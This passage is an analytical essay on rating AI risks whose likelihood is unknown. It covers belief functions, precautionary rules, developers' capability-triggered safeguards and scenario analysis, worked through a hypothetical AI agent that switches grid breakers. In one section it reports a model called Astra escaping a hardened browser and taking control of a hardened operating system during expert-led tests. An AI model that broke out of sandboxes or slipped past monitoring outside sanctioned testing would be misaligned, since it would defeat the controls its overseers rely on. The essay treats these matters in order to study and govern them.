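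Belief in a harm and belief in its absence don't have to add up to 1. Lohn illustrates this with a witness, Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony supports his guilt to a degree of 0.8. It doesn't support his innocence at all, because he may be guilty even if she is unreliable.

The triplet can distinguish between experts who give the same probability. An expert who puts an AI catastrophe at 25% might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], which is a claim to know everything relevant and to find catastrophe fairly implausible. Another might mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which also gives 25% under Lohn's conversion, but this expert has almost no evidence either way and considers catastrophe almost entirely plausible. A policymaker might fund precautions in response to the first expert and research in response to the second.

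### Combining two experts

Suppose expert A is 15% certain of catastrophe and expert B is 20% certain. Lohn shows that the combined result depends on whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or certainty that no catastrophe will occur. In both cases, the analyst multiplies each of A's weights by each of B's and checks whether the claims they support are compatible.

| Expert A | Expert B | Product | If the rest is ignorance | If the rest is certainty of safety |
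|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 0.15 | Catastrophe, 0.20 | 0.03 | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Catastrophe, 0.15 | The rest, 0.80 | 0.12 | Catastrophe | Conflict |
| The rest, 0.85 | Catastrophe, 0.20 | 0.17 | Catastrophe | Conflict |
| The rest, 0.85 | The rest, 0.80 | 0.68 | Ignorance | Safety |

If the rest is ignorance, the first three products all support catastrophe, because one expert's ignorance doesn't contradict the other's evidence. Belief is 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.32, which is higher than either expert's figure. Plausibility is 1, because neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe.

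If the rest is certainty of safety, only the first product supports catastrophe, and the experts contradict each other in the second and third. The total conflict is 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29. Dempster's rule throws the conflict away and scales up what is left, so belief and plausibility are both 0.03/(1 − 0.29) = 0.042. Yager's rule, named after Ronald Yager, counts the conflict as ignorance. Belief then stays at 0.03 and plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32. (For both of these cases, the brief's appendix misprints the 0.03 as 0.003 in the plausibility sum for Yager's rule, but the totals it gives are correct for 0.03.)

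The same two experts can therefore support a belief of 0.32 or of 0.03. An analyst who asked only "how certain are you of catastrophe?" would have to guess which applied. This is the best argument for Lohn's main recommendation, that policymakers should also ask how strong the evidence is for a harm and how strong it is against. The questions take a minute, and the answers are useful even to someone who never does the calculation.

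Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. Lohn also considers experts who are 30% reliable, which changes their triplets to [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Dempster's rule then gives a combined belief of 0.078, again higher than either expert's. If the experts had read the same articles, Lohn would use logarithmic pooling, a relative of the geometric mean, which gives 0.052. An operator whose engineers all relied on one test report would need the lower figure.

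### Turning belief back into a probability

An operator that weighs expected costs needs a single probability, which Lohn calculates as C/(C + N). This ignores the unknown part and gives 1/3 for the die. The most common alternative, the pignistic transformation, splits the unknown part equally between the outcomes, which gives 1/6 + 3/12 = 5/12, or about 42%. *The intersection probability* (2022) describes its use in the transferable belief model, a version of the theory that converts beliefs into probabilities when someone has to decide.

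The difference is much larger when ignorance dominates. Lohn gives triplets under which the skeptics and the concerned participants could have the same belief in catastrophe, even though their median probabilities differed 250-fold.

| Case | Triplet [C, N, I] | C/(C + N) | Ignorance split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| The die | [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 33% | 42% |
| Expert A, with the rest as ignorance | [0.15, 0, 0.85] | 100% | 57.5% |
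| Skeptics | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.1% | 25% |
| Concerned participants | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 25% | 50% |

With an equal split, the gap shrinks from 250-fold to twofold. So Lohn's demonstration that people who share a belief can give such widely different probabilities depends on his choice of formula.

His formula also turns expert A's 15% certainty into a 100% probability, because A has offered no evidence of safety. No sensible operator would accept that. An equal split is also flawed, because it gives 50% to any harm nobody knows anything about. If the form divided "no blackout" into "no incident" and "near miss", the blackout would get one third, though nobody would know any more about it. A footnote in the brief compares ignorance to an even prior, but combining the die's triplet with such a prior by Dempster's rule gives yet another answer, 4/9, or 44%.

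In *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, Smets blames most of the confusion and errors in this field on the use of the name Dempster-Shafer theory for several different models. An assessor who reports a probability derived from a triplet should at least name the formula used to derive it.

### Limits of the method

Lohn acknowledges that having several combination rules, which can give strange and varied results, is an important shortcoming. Suppose two investigators examine an unexplained breaker movement. One is 99% certain that a software flaw caused it, the other is 99% certain that a hijacker did, and each assigns the remaining 1% to lightning. Lightning is the only cause they both consider possible. Multiplying their 1% beliefs gives 0.0001, which Dempster's rule scales up to complete certainty that lightning moved the breaker. Yager's rule assigns the other 0.9999 to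 ignorance, which seems much more sensible.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl made a more basic criticism decades earlier. *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1990) interprets belief as the probability that the evidence is enough to prove a claim, which differs from the probability that the claim is true. An engineer choosing which component to replace wants to know how likely each one is to be faulty. The probability of proof might be more useful to a regulator deciding whether a supplier has proved its agent safe.

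Pearl shows that decisions based on belief can go wrong. In his example, Paul wins $1,000 if Peter correctly guesses whether Mary's sandwich is ham or turkey, and Peter guesses by tossing a coin. Paul has a 50% chance of winning. But neither result of the toss guarantees a win while the filling is unknown, so his belief in winning is 0. Learning the filling would raise his belief to 0.5, whether it was ham or turkey. Someone who acted on belief would therefore pay to learn the filling, even though either answer would leave the chance of winning at 50%.

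The gap between belief and plausibility can also disappear while the probability is still unknown, which can mislead an approver who uses the gap to measure ignorance. In a puzzle Pearl discusses, three prisoners are equally likely to be the guilty one, and a jailer names the second as innocent. Nobody knows whom the jailer would have named if the first prisoner were guilty, so the probability that the first is guilty could be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule nevertheless gives 1/2 for both belief and plausibility.

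For the grid case, the most relevant problem with belief functions is that they handle conditional knowledge badly. The operator may know how often the interlock misses a dangerous command without knowing how often the agent issues one. Pearl shows that belief functions can't fully represent this kind of knowledge, which makes up most of a causal model. The workaround practitioners usually use gives odd results. If an engineer is 90% certain that the interlock will work when the network is busy and 70% certain that it will work when the network is quiet, she should be at least 70% certain overall, but the workaround multiplies the two figures and gives 63%.

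Lohn quotes Pearl's remark that belief functions "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". In the 1990 paper, Pearl goes on to object that the methods for combining evidence can't use this richness, and that simpler methods based on likelihoods compete with them. Both remarks support using belief and plausibility to describe evidence, but the second is a reason not to rely on them for the final decision. Lohn mainly wants to help people think and communicate about risk, so Pearl's objections weaken Lohn's calculations more than his two questions.

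### Can experts measure their own ignorance?

A triplet is useful only if experts can fill it in. Lohn suggests asking what fraction of the information needed for the assessment an expert has. The answer is half in the die example, because anyone can count six faces and see that three are hidden. Nobody knows how much information is needed to assess an AI catastrophe, so an expert who claims to have 30% of it is also estimating the total.

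Lohn concedes that belief and plausibility, like probability, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that policymakers should be as sceptical of them as of probability. He thinks experts might do worse with them, because analysts have more practice estimating probabilities, or better, if judging a source's reliability is easier than judging whether its claim is true. He hopes there will never be enough AI catastrophes to show which approach works better.

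The evidence is mixed. The epidemiologists and ecologists whose 80% ranges contained the truth only 68% of the time underestimated their ignorance, even though the question format was designed to prevent this. But Lyon (2017) reports empirical results supporting a method that treats people's probabilities as vague in order to make the group's combined estimate more accurate, so the vagueness may carry some information.

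The operator could find out by adding yes-or-no questions to its engineers' calibration test and asking for a triplet on each. If the engineers who report more ignorance are also wrong more often, the operator should give some weight to their triplets for the blackout. Otherwise, the ignorance figure probably reflects temperament, and the operator should ignore it.

### Three entries for the grid case

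The panel can fill in the likelihood field with belief and plausibility. If it judges that it has 30% of the information it needs, with 1 percentage point supporting a blackout and 29 supporting safety, the triplet is [0.01, 0.29, 0.70], where 0.70 is the share of information still missing.

| Method | Entry for a deadly blackout caused by the agent |
|---|---|
| Range | 0.1% to 20% a year, the lowest and highest of five experts' estimates |
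| Likelihood with confidence | No likelihood assigned: limited evidence, low agreement. If a dangerous command takes effect, a deadly blackout is unlikely (high confidence) |
| Belief and plausibility | Belief 1%, plausibility 71%, for the coming year |

Almost all of the 71% plausibility reflects ignorance, and a new system that nobody had studied would score 100%. Lohn expects such figures to motivate more aggressive policy in some cases, but approvers could equally learn to disregard plausibility, since it would be high for every unfamiliar project. Converting the triplet to a single probability doesn't help much either, because Lohn's formula gives 3.3% and an equal split gives 36%.

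The range seems the most useful entry for the operator, because an approver can compare it with the 1 in 1,000 break-even point. It needs a sentence beside it describing the evidence, and the IPCC's wording works well for this. The separate rating for the spread of faults is also worth keeping, because the operator can use it to focus the next round of testing on the agent rather than the network.

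None of these entries fits a form that requires a single likelihood band. On the Australian pilot form, the range covers all but the very bottom of "rare" and more than half of "unlikely". A severe harm is rated medium if it is "rare" and high if it is "unlikely", so the operator still needs a rule for choosing between the two bands.

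## Precautionary rules for unknown likelihoods

Before anyone examines the agent, the operator could settle the choice between "rare" and "unlikely" by adopting a precautionary default, a rule that determines which rating or safeguard applies when the likelihood is unknown. The rule has three parts: the harm that triggers it, the evidence required for that harm, and the response. For example, a company might decide that if an AI system could kill people (the harm) and engineers can describe a feasible way for this to happen (the evidence), a human must approve each of the system's actions (the response).

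According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, most versions of the precautionary principle share the elements of harm, uncertainty and action. The principle is a more general form of "better safe than sorry", and its supporters were partly reacting to cases such as asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger of asbestos while its link with lung disease was unproven, and by the time there was proof, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

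The parts of a precautionary rule can vary greatly from one wording to another. Two examples are the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, and the Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote in 1998.

| | Rio | Wingspread |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Any threat to human health or the environment |
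| Evidence | Less than full scientific certainty | Cause and effect not fully established |
| Response | Do not use the uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures | Take precautions, and make the activity's proponent bear the burden of proof |

A government can comply with the Rio Declaration by doing very little, because the declaration only removes an excuse for delay. The Wingspread Statement requires action, and a much smaller harm can trigger that requirement. Neither sets a minimum amount of evidence.

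### Raising the rating

The mildest kind of default changes a rating. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment* tells Australian officers to choose the higher rating where there is "uncertainty or disagreement" about the right one. Four of the operator's five experts gave estimates in the "rare" band, which makes a severe risk medium on the pilot's matrix. The fifth said 20%, which is "unlikely" and makes the risk high. Under the agency's rule, the operator should enter "high" because of the fifth expert's estimate alone. Using the median estimate would have given a rating of "medium".

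This is a reasonable result for a deadly blackout, but the rule makes the rating depend on the size of the panel. If the operator consults enough people, one of them will disagree. The rule is tolerable because the response to a high rating is mild. The project gets more scrutiny, and the agency tells officers to consider its expected benefits before deciding whether to proceed with significant risks that they can mitigate.

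The Australian rule also does not change the probability estimate. Some philosophers would instead build caution into the estimate by giving evidence of danger more weight than evidence of safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this idea to Hans Jonas and his "heuristic of fear". Critics reply that systematically discounting evidence on one side distorts beliefs. Winkler and colleagues' screening example supports the critics, since a "cautious" false-positive rate made the danger to a newborn look smaller than it was. It seems better to estimate the likelihood as accurately as possible and apply the caution to the rating or the safeguards.

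### Shifting the burden of proof

A rule that shifts the burden of proof requires the person who wants to carry out an activity to show that it is safe enough, whereas normally a regulator who wants to restrict it has to show that it is dangerous. Anthropic adopted such a rule for itself in 2024, when it began to require an affirmative case that its models were far enough from dangerous capability levels.

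How demanding a precautionary rule is depends on its standard of proof. If a regulator required the grid operator to demonstrate a blackout rate below 1 in 10,000 from operating records alone, the operator would need about 30,000 system-years of records, so the rule would amount to a ban. If the regulator also accepted tests of the interlock and an argument based on the causal steps leading to a blackout, the operator might meet the standard in a few months.

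### Ignoring the likelihood

A rule can also let severity alone trigger safeguards. The operator might require a human to approve every action of any system that could kill more than 100 people, and leave the likelihood field blank. AI developers' capability thresholds work similarly. A company adds safeguards once its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, without estimating how many novices will try. Engineers can test for such a capability but not for the probability of a catastrophe. But a severity rule treats an agent that controls one dangerous breaker for an hour a year the same as one that controls the whole network all the time.

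A ban goes further and prohibits the activity. Jackson and colleagues trace proposals for AI "red lines" partly to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable however well people manage them. The chemical weapons and landmine treaties are weak precedents for banning something because of a harm nobody has seen, since these weapons had already killed many people when governments banned them.

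### What the EU Code requires

Recital 7 of the EU's Code of Practice, as published on the Future of Life Institute's site, recognises the importance of the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. The only practical consequence it draws is that signatories should take current trends in AI adoption and research into account when they identify systemic risks. A company therefore has to consider harms that might arise if those trends continue, but the recital contains no rule for rating those harms. Under Recital 3, scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, which is hard to apply when the risk is unknown.

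Commitment 4 contains stronger precautions. Under Measure 4.1, a company defines measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explains how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must also include a safety margin that allows for later improvements in capability, for tests that miss some of what the model can do, and for people getting around the safeguards. Suppose a company would find a model unacceptable if it could solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks. If past tests have understated its models' abilities by up to 15 percentage points, the company should act when a model scores 45%.

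Measure 4.2 in effect shifts the burden of proof onto signatories, who may proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. A company that doesn't know whether they are acceptable has not met that condition. If it finds a risk unacceptable, or expects to soon, it must take measures such as restricting or recalling the model and adding safeguards, then assess the risk again. The main weakness is that each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, though it must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

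### Developers that could not rule a capability out

Several developers have applied safeguards without knowing whether a model needed them. In 2025, Anthropic's policy required stricter protections, called ASL-3, for any model that reached certain capability thresholds or that the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below them. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

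Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Claude Opus 4 triggered this rule in May 2025. The model clearly outperformed its predecessor on some tasks related to such weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 protections, so it released the model with them. The protections included stronger security against theft of the model and classifiers, which are AI systems that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of harmful information. Anthropic expected the classifiers to block some legitimate requests and said it might remove the protections if it later found them unnecessary.

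The trigger distinguished between models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4 did not approach the threshold, and it ruled out the need for the even stricter ASL-4 protections for Opus 4.

OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rates the agent "High" in biology and chemistry, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The card treats the test results as a lower bound on the agent's ability, because better prompting or further training might reveal more. According to Fortune (2025), the resulting safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging potentially unsafe ones for expert review. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the rating in *Risky Business*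 as the kind of precaution that emerging technologies need.

In 2026, OpenAI gave a model a precautionary rating that turned out to be correct within a month. The company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for its unreleased model Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and monitored all uses in which the model acted as an agent.

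By 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it did. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

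The first announcement came 25 days before the confirmation, so the precautions covered the period when OpenAI knew least about the model. But one confirmed case is weak evidence of how often such a trigger is right. Developers could provide better evidence by publishing how many of their "cannot rule out" ratings they later confirmed, withdrew or left unresolved.

These ratings measure capability, so they don't establish how likely a catastrophe is. The phrase "cannot rule out" is vague because no finite set of tests can completely rule out a capability. Unless companies explain how much doubt they consider enough, two companies with the same test results could reach opposite decisions.

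### Anthropic's weaker pledge to pause

When a default rule requires a very burdensome response, people have a reason not to trigger it. Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 24 February 2026, removed that general commitment. The company argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

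Under Version 3.0, Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving models far more capable than those that triggered ASL-3. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk, but Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards. For many other cases, the strictest measures became industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections. Its changelog lists four more revisions of the policy by July 2026.

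Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report Anthropic's concern that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. They also point out that the pledge had always had an escape clause, which from the second version on let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund expect the new policy to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, but they still prefer it to a promise the company would not have kept.

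The change weakened a precautionary default. The old wording implied a pause whenever the risk was unacceptable, unless Anthropic could invoke the escape clause. Under version 3.0, Anthropic commits to delay only when it has good evidence that its competitors are behind or have strong safeguards. Other organisations writing their own rules can learn from this that a company is more likely to admit it cannot rule out a danger if the response is a few weeks of extra testing rather than an indefinite halt.

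### Maximin

Decision theorists have tried to state the precautionary principle formally. The best-known candidate is maximin, which compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires a ranking of outcomes but no probabilities. (A related rule, minimax regret, looks at how much worse each outcome is than what another choice would have achieved.)

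Maximin can be absurdly cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one option is worth 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, because 6 is better than 5. It would do so even if someone knew that the circumstances favouring the second option had a 99% probability. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner drew on John Rawls to restrict the rule to cases that meet four conditions:

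1. Nobody can estimate the likelihoods reliably.
2. The decision makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

The grid case arguably meets the first and last conditions, and perhaps the second, since $2 million a year is little compared with many deaths. But the guaranteed minimum must be acceptable, and here it isn't. The industry had ten deadly blackouts in 2,000 network-years, almost none of which involved automated controls. A deadly blackout is therefore the worst outcome whether or not the operator installs the agent, so maximin favors neither choice. Maximin works better when one option is safe, as when a journal decides whether to print instructions for making a dangerous virus.

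### Sunstein's catastrophic-harm principle

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects strong versions of the precautionary principle but defends a narrower one for catastrophes. His paper *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives three reasons to take precautions against worst-case scenarios. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may delay unjustifiably when the costs are immediate and the benefits come much later. Risks with unknown probabilities also call for different treatment from risks with known ones.

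*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) adds a principle for irreversible harms. When regulators don't know how large or likely such a harm is, Sunstein wants them to buy an "option", which means giving up something now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later.

The grid operator could preserve its option to stop using the AI agent by keeping its engineers trained to switch the network by hand. Suppose this training costs $400,000 a year. Without it, an operator that discovered a fault in the agent would have to keep running the agent for 18 months while retraining its staff. If the faulty agent had a 1% chance a year of causing a $2 billion blackout, the expected loss over those 18 months would be $30 million. The training is therefore worth its price if the operator has more than about a 1.3% chance each year of discovering such a fault.

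In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein considered maximin particularly important for extremely bad outcomes. In a later article, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, he warns that maximin has serious problems when removing the worst case would impose high risks and costs, create uncertain new risks, or eliminate large benefits or "miracles". He mentions AI as a possible application. It is a difficult one because some people who fear a catastrophe from AI also expect it to cure diseases.

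Stewart, in *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty*, goes further and denies that uncertainty by itself justifies precaution. But he wants regulators to consider society's aversion to large harms and the value of learning more before a risky activity proceeds. For the grid case, his advice and Sunstein's would probably overlap, since a trial with the breakers disconnected is an easy way to learn more.

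### Steel's test of proportion

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), the philosopher Daniel Steel requires precautions to be proportionate, by which he means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the precautionary principle that justifies it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the consistent precautions.

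Suppose the operator adopts the rule "avoid anything that could plausibly cause a deadly blackout". The rule counts against using the agent, but it also counts against leaving the switching to engineers, who could plausibly cause one too. Rejecting the agent under this rule therefore fails the consistency test.

The operator can fix this by demanding better evidence. Agents had four unexplained breaker movements in their 20 system-years. If engineers had six in 200, a rule that applies only to the option with more frequent stray movements would count against the agent and not the engineers. The operator can then apply the efficiency test. If limiting how many breakers the agent can open in an hour would remove enough of the danger, the operator should choose that over a ban.

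### Can precaution forbid everything?

Steel's test is largely an answer to an objection that Sunstein made famous. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that the strong form of the principle is paralysing, "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between", because each option creates its own risks.

AI developers have already run into this problem. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may mistakenly interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI acknowledges that this can include defensive cybersecurity, so a precaution against attacks could delay repairs to some security flaws. Anthropic also made a version of Sunstein's objection when it weakened its pledge, claiming that pausing could make the world less safe. A company that earns money by continuing has an incentive to believe this,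 but the argument could still be correct.

The consistency test prevents paralysis when the evidence against one option is stronger than the evidence against the others, but it may rule out every precaution when the evidence against each option is equally weak. The decision maker then has to compare likelihoods or choose the option that is easiest to reverse.

### Imaginable harms and plausible harms

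Critics also complain that anyone with enough imagination can trigger a precautionary rule. The philosopher David Resnik's version therefore requires reasonable measures only against threats that are both serious and plausible. Showing that a threat is plausible takes scientific arguments, which can draw on criteria such as coherence, explanatory power, analogy, precedent, precision and simplicity. For Resnik, a plausible threat doesn't have to be probable, and people may accept a threat as plausible while thinking it almost impossible.

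The blackout passes this test easily. Engineers know how a wrong switching command spreads through a network, and investigators traced one past blackout to automated controls. A program that summarises meeting minutes is surprisingly hard to dismiss. It could leave out a warning about a cracked valve, and the valve could fail because the maintenance team didn't repair it. That story is coherent, and people have died in industrial accidents after someone failed to pass on a warning.

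Resnik's criteria therefore need to be supplemented with a more specific rule. Anthropic's trigger for Opus 4 is a useful model because it relied on observations, including improved scores on relevant tasks and reports from outside testers. For the minutes program, a company could require evidence that staff rely on the summaries for safety decisions. However, a new harm may produce no observations before it happens, so the rule should include at least one trigger based on what a system has access to, such as breakers or dangerous pathogens.

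### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

A very unlikely threat can dominate a comparison of expected losses if its claimed stakes are large enough. Suppose someone claims that the switching agent has a 1 in a trillion chance of starting a chain of events that ends humanity, and that this would prevent 10 quadrillion future lives. The expected loss is 10,000 lives. A 1% chance of a blackout that kills 1,000 people has an expected loss of only 10, so an operator who ranked threats by expected loss would have to ignore the blackout and work on the far-fetched threat. If the operator lowered the probability, the claimant could add more future lives. Nick Bostrom made the same point in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger gets his victim's wallet by promising a large enough reward.

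A far-fetched story in which installing an AI agent destroys humanity is a problem for expected-value calculations, and a worse one for maximin, which ignores probabilities entirely. A precautionary default that requires real evidence is less exposed, because the claimant can't make up for missing evidence by raising the stakes. Someone could also invent an equally improbable story in which the agent saves humanity, and the same reasoning would then support installing it.

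A minimum probability would also block such stories, but it could miss small risks that add up. If a regulator ignored every risk below 1 in 100,000 a year, 1,000 operators could each install an agent with a 1 in a million annual risk, and the country would face a combined risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. The regulator should therefore apply its cut-off to the combined risk from all the agents, especially if they run on the same model and could fail at the same time.

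### When everything is rated high

A default can also raise too many ratings, as in the earlier example of an agency whose 40 AI uses were all rated high. If three of the 40 are dangerous, a reviewer who picks one at random has a 7.5% chance of picking a dangerous one. If a narrower trigger flags ten uses, including all three dangerous ones, a reviewer who picks from those ten has a 30% chance.

Identical precautionary ratings are a more serious problem for some purposes than for others. OpenAI rated both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 thinking "High" in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence in either case. The rating doesn't show which model is more dangerous, but it activated the safeguards for both. Identical ratings are a much bigger problem for an agency that uses them to allocate its reviewers' time.

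A simple remedy is to record why each rating is high, so that reviewers can distinguish "high by default, because no one has tested the interlock" from "high, because the interlock failed 12 of 100 tests". The first kind of entry should also name the test that would lower the rating and a deadline for running it. Otherwise a temporary precaution can easily become permanent, and project officers will learn that better evidence doesn't help them.

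### Two defaults for the grid case

Two similar-sounding precautionary rules can lead the operator to opposite decisions. Default A resembles the burden-of-proof part of the Wingspread Statement, and default B resembles the Rio Declaration.

| | Default A | Default B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A deadly regional blackout | A deadly regional blackout |
| Evidence | Applies until the operator shows that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year | Applies if engineers can describe a plausible route to the harm |
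| Response | The agent may not operate breakers | The operator must adopt cost-effective safeguards without waiting for certainty |
| Decision | Reject the agent | Install the agent with safeguards |

Under default A, the 20 clean years don't help, because they are compatible with a risk of up to 13.9% a year. The causal model gives a lower limit of 1 in 16,000 if the interlock blocks all 3,000 test commands. But there is a 1% chance that the model is seriously flawed, in which case the risk is 2.4% a year, and including this raises the total to about 1 in 3,300. This does not meet the standard, so the operator must reject the agent.

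Under default B, the operator looks for safeguards that are worth their cost. Suppose having an engineer approve every command would cost $600,000 a year and remove 90% of the risk. If a blackout would cost $2 billion, the safeguard is worthwhile when the original risk is above 1 in 3,000 a year. All five experts put it higher than that, so the operator pays for the engineer and switches the agent on.

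Default A fails Steel's consistency test if it applies to everyone. The operator's human staff have a clean record of 200 years, which shows only that their risk is below about 1.5% a year, so the rule would also bar them from operating the breakers. The operator could limit the rule to new systems, but it would then accept an unproven risk because it is familiar.

Default B has no rule for rejecting the agent when the remaining risk outweighs the benefits. After paying the engineer, the operator saves $1.4 million a year. If the median expert is right that the original risk is 1%, the remaining 0.1% risk has an expected cost of $2 million a year, so the agent still isn't worth having. The operator needs a separate rule for this, such as the Australian instruction to consider benefits before proceeding. The operator also needs a rough idea of the likelihood, because it can't call a safeguard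 cost-effective without judging whether the risk is above 1 in 3,000.

Default A need not be a permanent ban. Suppose the operator also installs the mechanical limit on breaker movements, which has a 5% chance of being inadequate, independently of any flaw in the causal model. The total risk then falls to about 1 in 13,500 a year, which meets the standard. The operator could then switch the agent on if Default A allows tests and causal arguments as proof, as well as years of operation.

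## Assessing scenarios without assigning them likelihoods

Default A uses a probability as its standard of proof, and default B requires one for judging whether a safeguard is worth its cost. An assessor who has no probability to offer can instead describe a specific path to the harm and ask what would happen, what would have to be true for it to happen, and whether the safeguards would hold.

The grid operator can make a good start on all three. Its engineers can work out which hospitals would lose power if the agent opened four particular breakers on a hot afternoon. They can list the conditions that would let the fault spread, and run the sequence on a simulator to see whether the interlock blocks it. They don't have to agree on whether such an afternoon comes once in a hundred years or once in a hundred thousand. (The branches of an event tree are scenarios too, but those carry probabilities.)

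### Rules for choosing scenarios

An assessor can invent any number of scenarios, so she needs a rule for choosing a few. Four common kinds of scenario exercise differ mainly in the rule they use.

| Kind of exercise | Which scenarios the assessor chooses | Example from the grid case |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory scenarios | A handful that differ widely on the factors nobody can predict | By 2035, agents run most networks and share one supplier, or operators have gone back to manual switching |
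| Worst-case analysis | The most harmful outcome that the available evidence allows | The region has no power for two weeks during a heatwave |
| Reasonable worst case | The most harmful version left after discarding the far-fetched ones | The region has no power for 30 hours on a hot day |
| Stress test | Conditions severe enough to strain a particular safeguard | The agent sends a bad command while 40 false alarms sound |

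In 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science wrote five exploratory scenarios for AI in 2030. It built them by combining different outcomes of five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries get on with one another. In one scenario, many people misuse a wide range of moderately capable systems. In another, AI falls short of expectations. The office presented all five as plausible futures, not forecasts, so that officials could test how a proposed policy would fare in each. Five scenarios leave out many possible combinations, since even two outcomes per uncertainty would produce 32.

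In its annual stress test of large banks, the US Federal Reserve describes a severe hypothetical recession and calculates whether the banks would keep enough capital to survive it, without claiming the recession is likely. Some banks also run the test in reverse, starting from their own failure and looking for events that could cause it. The grid operator could run a reverse test by searching for the smallest set of breakers that would black out the region if the agent opened them in the wrong order.

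Only the reasonable worst case openly uses probability to choose the scenario. The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* defines it as the worst plausible form a risk could take after officials discount highly unlikely variations, so someone has to decide what counts as highly unlikely. This is easier than choosing between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, but an assessor who knows little about AI may discard a scenario for the same reason that an Australian officer might enter "rare".

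### When US agencies had no probability to report

US federal agencies have dealt with this problem for decades, because the National Environmental Policy Act requires them to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality, which oversaw these reviews, issued a rule for agencies that lacked important information and either could not get it or found it too expensive to get. They had to analyze the worst case and include "an indication of the probability or improbability of its occurrence".

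In an example from a 1981 memorandum, an agency that didn't know how many young fish a power plant's cooling system would suck in had to disclose and consider the possibility of losing the whole fishery. The council also wanted the analysis to cover a range of milder and more probable events, so describing a single disaster was not enough.

The council replaced the rule in 1986 because it had come to think the rule encouraged endless speculation. The new rule required agencies to summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the possible impacts using generally accepted scientific methods. Agencies had to consider catastrophic impacts even if their probability was low, as long as the analysis had credible scientific support and was not pure conjecture. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1989 that agencies no longer had to prepare a worst-case analysis.

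The 1986 wording suits the grid case well. Engineers use accepted methods to calculate how a fault spreads, so the operator would have to study the blackout even if it had no idea how often an AI agent would start one. The rule works less well when people dispute the mechanism, as they do for human extinction caused by AI, because they would also disagree about which evidence is credible.

### The Mothers for Peace case

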